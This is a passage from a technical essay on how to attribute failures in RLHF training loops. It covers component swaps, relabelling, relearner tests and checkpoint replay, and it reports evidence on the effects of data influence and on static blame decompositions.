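where D_S is the total size of the stage's updates, η is the learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, L_γ depends on how curved the loss and the performance measure are, and K − k_S is the number of steps from the stage's start to the end of training. Doubling the size of a stage's updates makes the bound four times as large, and more remaining training makes it grow exponentially. The bound is therefore least reassuring about early stages, such as the first round of a long loop.

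They checked the estimates by retraining without each stage in turn. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.86 and 0.98 on a dataset of online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity, and between 0.55 and 0.84 on a set of face photographs. The results are encouraging, but the models were classifiers trained on fixed datasets, so skipping a stage could not change the data in later ones. If developers skipped round one of an RLHF loop but kept the labels from later rounds, they would be training on outputs from a policy that would not have existed without round one.

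### Questions with definite answers

Bulbulia warns that a causal question is only as clear as its intervention. "Weight loss" is too vague an intervention, because exercise and cancer both cause it. "Less optimisation" is similarly vague, because it can mean a heavier KL penalty, fewer training steps or best-of-n sampling. Two methods can give very different true rewards at the same KL divergence, as best-of-10 and exponential reweighting did earlier. "A better reward model" can likewise mean a larger network, more labels or labels on a later policy's outputs.

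Several narrower questions do have definite answers:

| Intervention | What stays fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score every saved policy with every saved reward model | All policies and reward models | Computing the scores |
| Swap one component at a named round | Everything before that round, and the other components in it | At least one policy-training run, plus new labels if later rounds collect them |
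| Relabel a fixed set of outputs | The outputs, and so the policy that produced them | New labels |
| Train a relearner | The finished reward model | A full policy-training run |
| Replay from a checkpoint | Everything before the checkpoint, and the later data if developers reuse them | Storage and computing, plus new labels if developers collect the later data again |

Scoring every policy with every reward model takes the least work, since it requires no training or labels. After four rounds there are five policies, including the starting one, and four reward models, which makes 20 mean scores, each measured relative to the same reward model's score for the starting policy. In the example, the policy trained to λ = 2 on the faulty reward model scores 2.64 above the starting policy under that model and 3.17 below it under the corrected one. A policy trained to λ = 2 on the corrected scores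 is about 0.35 above the starting policy under both. Comparing the scores points to the outputs on which the reward models disagree, but only labels can show which model is right, and an error that all the reward models share won't show up.

Developers can measure one component's effect in a particular setting by swapping only that component at a specified round. For example, they could run round two twice from the same checkpoint, with the same optimisation strength, prompts and random seeds but with reward models fitted to different labels. If there is a round three, they also need a rule for whether it uses the recorded data or fresh outputs from the changed policy.

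A single swap can't reveal an interaction between two components, because measuring the interaction takes all four combinations of them. Three components in each of four rounds give 12 possible swaps and 4,096 combinations, which is too many to run. Results also vary by chance between runs, which makes each combination's average uncertain. The interaction is calculated from four of these averages, so its standard error is 2σ/√n, where n is the number of independent runs per combination and σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ were 2.7 points, as in Ackermann and colleagues' PPO runs, three runs per combination would give a standard error of about 3.1 points, so an interaction of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

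Developers can separate labeller error from other errors by taking a fixed set of outputs that people have already judged and asking others, perhaps experts with more time, to judge them again. The policy can't affect the result, because the outputs don't change. Ziegler and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared their own choices of summary with their labellers'. If developers also refit the reward model to the new labels, they learn how much the labeller error affected its scores. But relabelling can't reveal errors on outputs outside the set, or errors that both groups of labellers make.

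A relearner is a new policy trained on a finished reward model to test whether the model can guide a policy that did not develop alongside it. McKinney and colleagues found that some reward models could not. Developers have to specify where the new policy starts, and how strongly and for how long it trains. The test doesn't show which earlier policy or batch of labels caused a failure, so it is better for deciding whether to reuse a reward model than for explaining how the model went wrong.

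Developers can test the effect of a single event, such as a bad batch of labels or a change in learning rate, by restoring an earlier checkpoint and continuing training without that event. This requires more than the saved weights. Zhang and colleagues' method assumes a record of the training trajectory, the optimiser's internal states and the hyperparameters, and they say that its use on very large models remains an open question. For RLHF, developers would also have to save the reward model and the sampled outputs. Replaying several times with only the random seed changed is also useful. If the failure often disappears, chance played a large part in it, and dividing the blame between optimiser, reward model and data will not account for that part.

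### When a static decomposition is good enough

A static decomposition can still be adequate. If the reward model is frozen and the policy is fixed, the reward model's error on that policy's outputs has a definite size. The earlier sum of sampling, shift and approximation error equals that error exactly, and developers can tell from each term what kind of remedy would reduce that term. The terms would be different for another policy, but that doesn't matter if developers intend to deploy this one.

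Experiments that vary one factor at a time, such as Gao and colleagues' comparison of reward-model sizes, are also sound because they measure that factor's effect under stated conditions rather than dividing the blame for a failure among several factors.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point also makes the order of repairs matter less, although their effects still don't add up. Suppose the developers in the example had trained only to λ = 0.2, where the KL divergence is 0.0025 nats, and were considering two repairs: lowering λ to 0.1 and correcting the scores. They would credit the correct scores with 0.009 if they made that repair first and 0.004 if they made it second. These answers still differ by a factor of about two, but the difference is now 0.005 units of true reward instead of 3.486. A small KL divergence keeps the difference small only if the rare outputs are not catastrophically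 bad.

There is also evidence that feedback through the data can be small over short periods. Rege proves that the average gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small and the policy keeps trying every option. Liu and colleagues separate a sample's influence into an optimisation effect, which works through later updates, and a sampling effect, which works through later data. They say the two are generally "entangled rather than separable", but in their experiments, leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference.

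They tested this on two simulated walking robots over two consecutive rounds of training. They removed groups of samples, retrained with freshly collected data, and correlated the actual effects with the estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates ranked the groups perfectly.

| Method of estimation | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients only | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
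| Optimisation and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

This is the best available evidence for the static view, but it does not extend to an RLHF loop. The correlations are low with either method, so the data may have effects that both miss. Each robot's reward formula is also fixed, whereas in a loop with refitting, new data also change the reward model.

Liu and colleagues also bound the relative size of the sampling effect after H rounds by (eH)^α − 1, where α combines the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the data to the policy. After 100 rounds, the bound is about 6% if α is 0.01 and 75% if α is 0.1. The proof requires the learning rate to fall steadily from round to round. Developers who train hard between refits therefore have little reason to rely on the bound.

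Developers can make many practical decisions without calculating shares of the blame. A developer who has just trained the policy to λ = 2 on faulty scores can use the table of four outcomes to see which change would help most from there. The best choice is to correct the scores and leave the optimiser alone, even though the optimiser's Shapley share is at least 45%.
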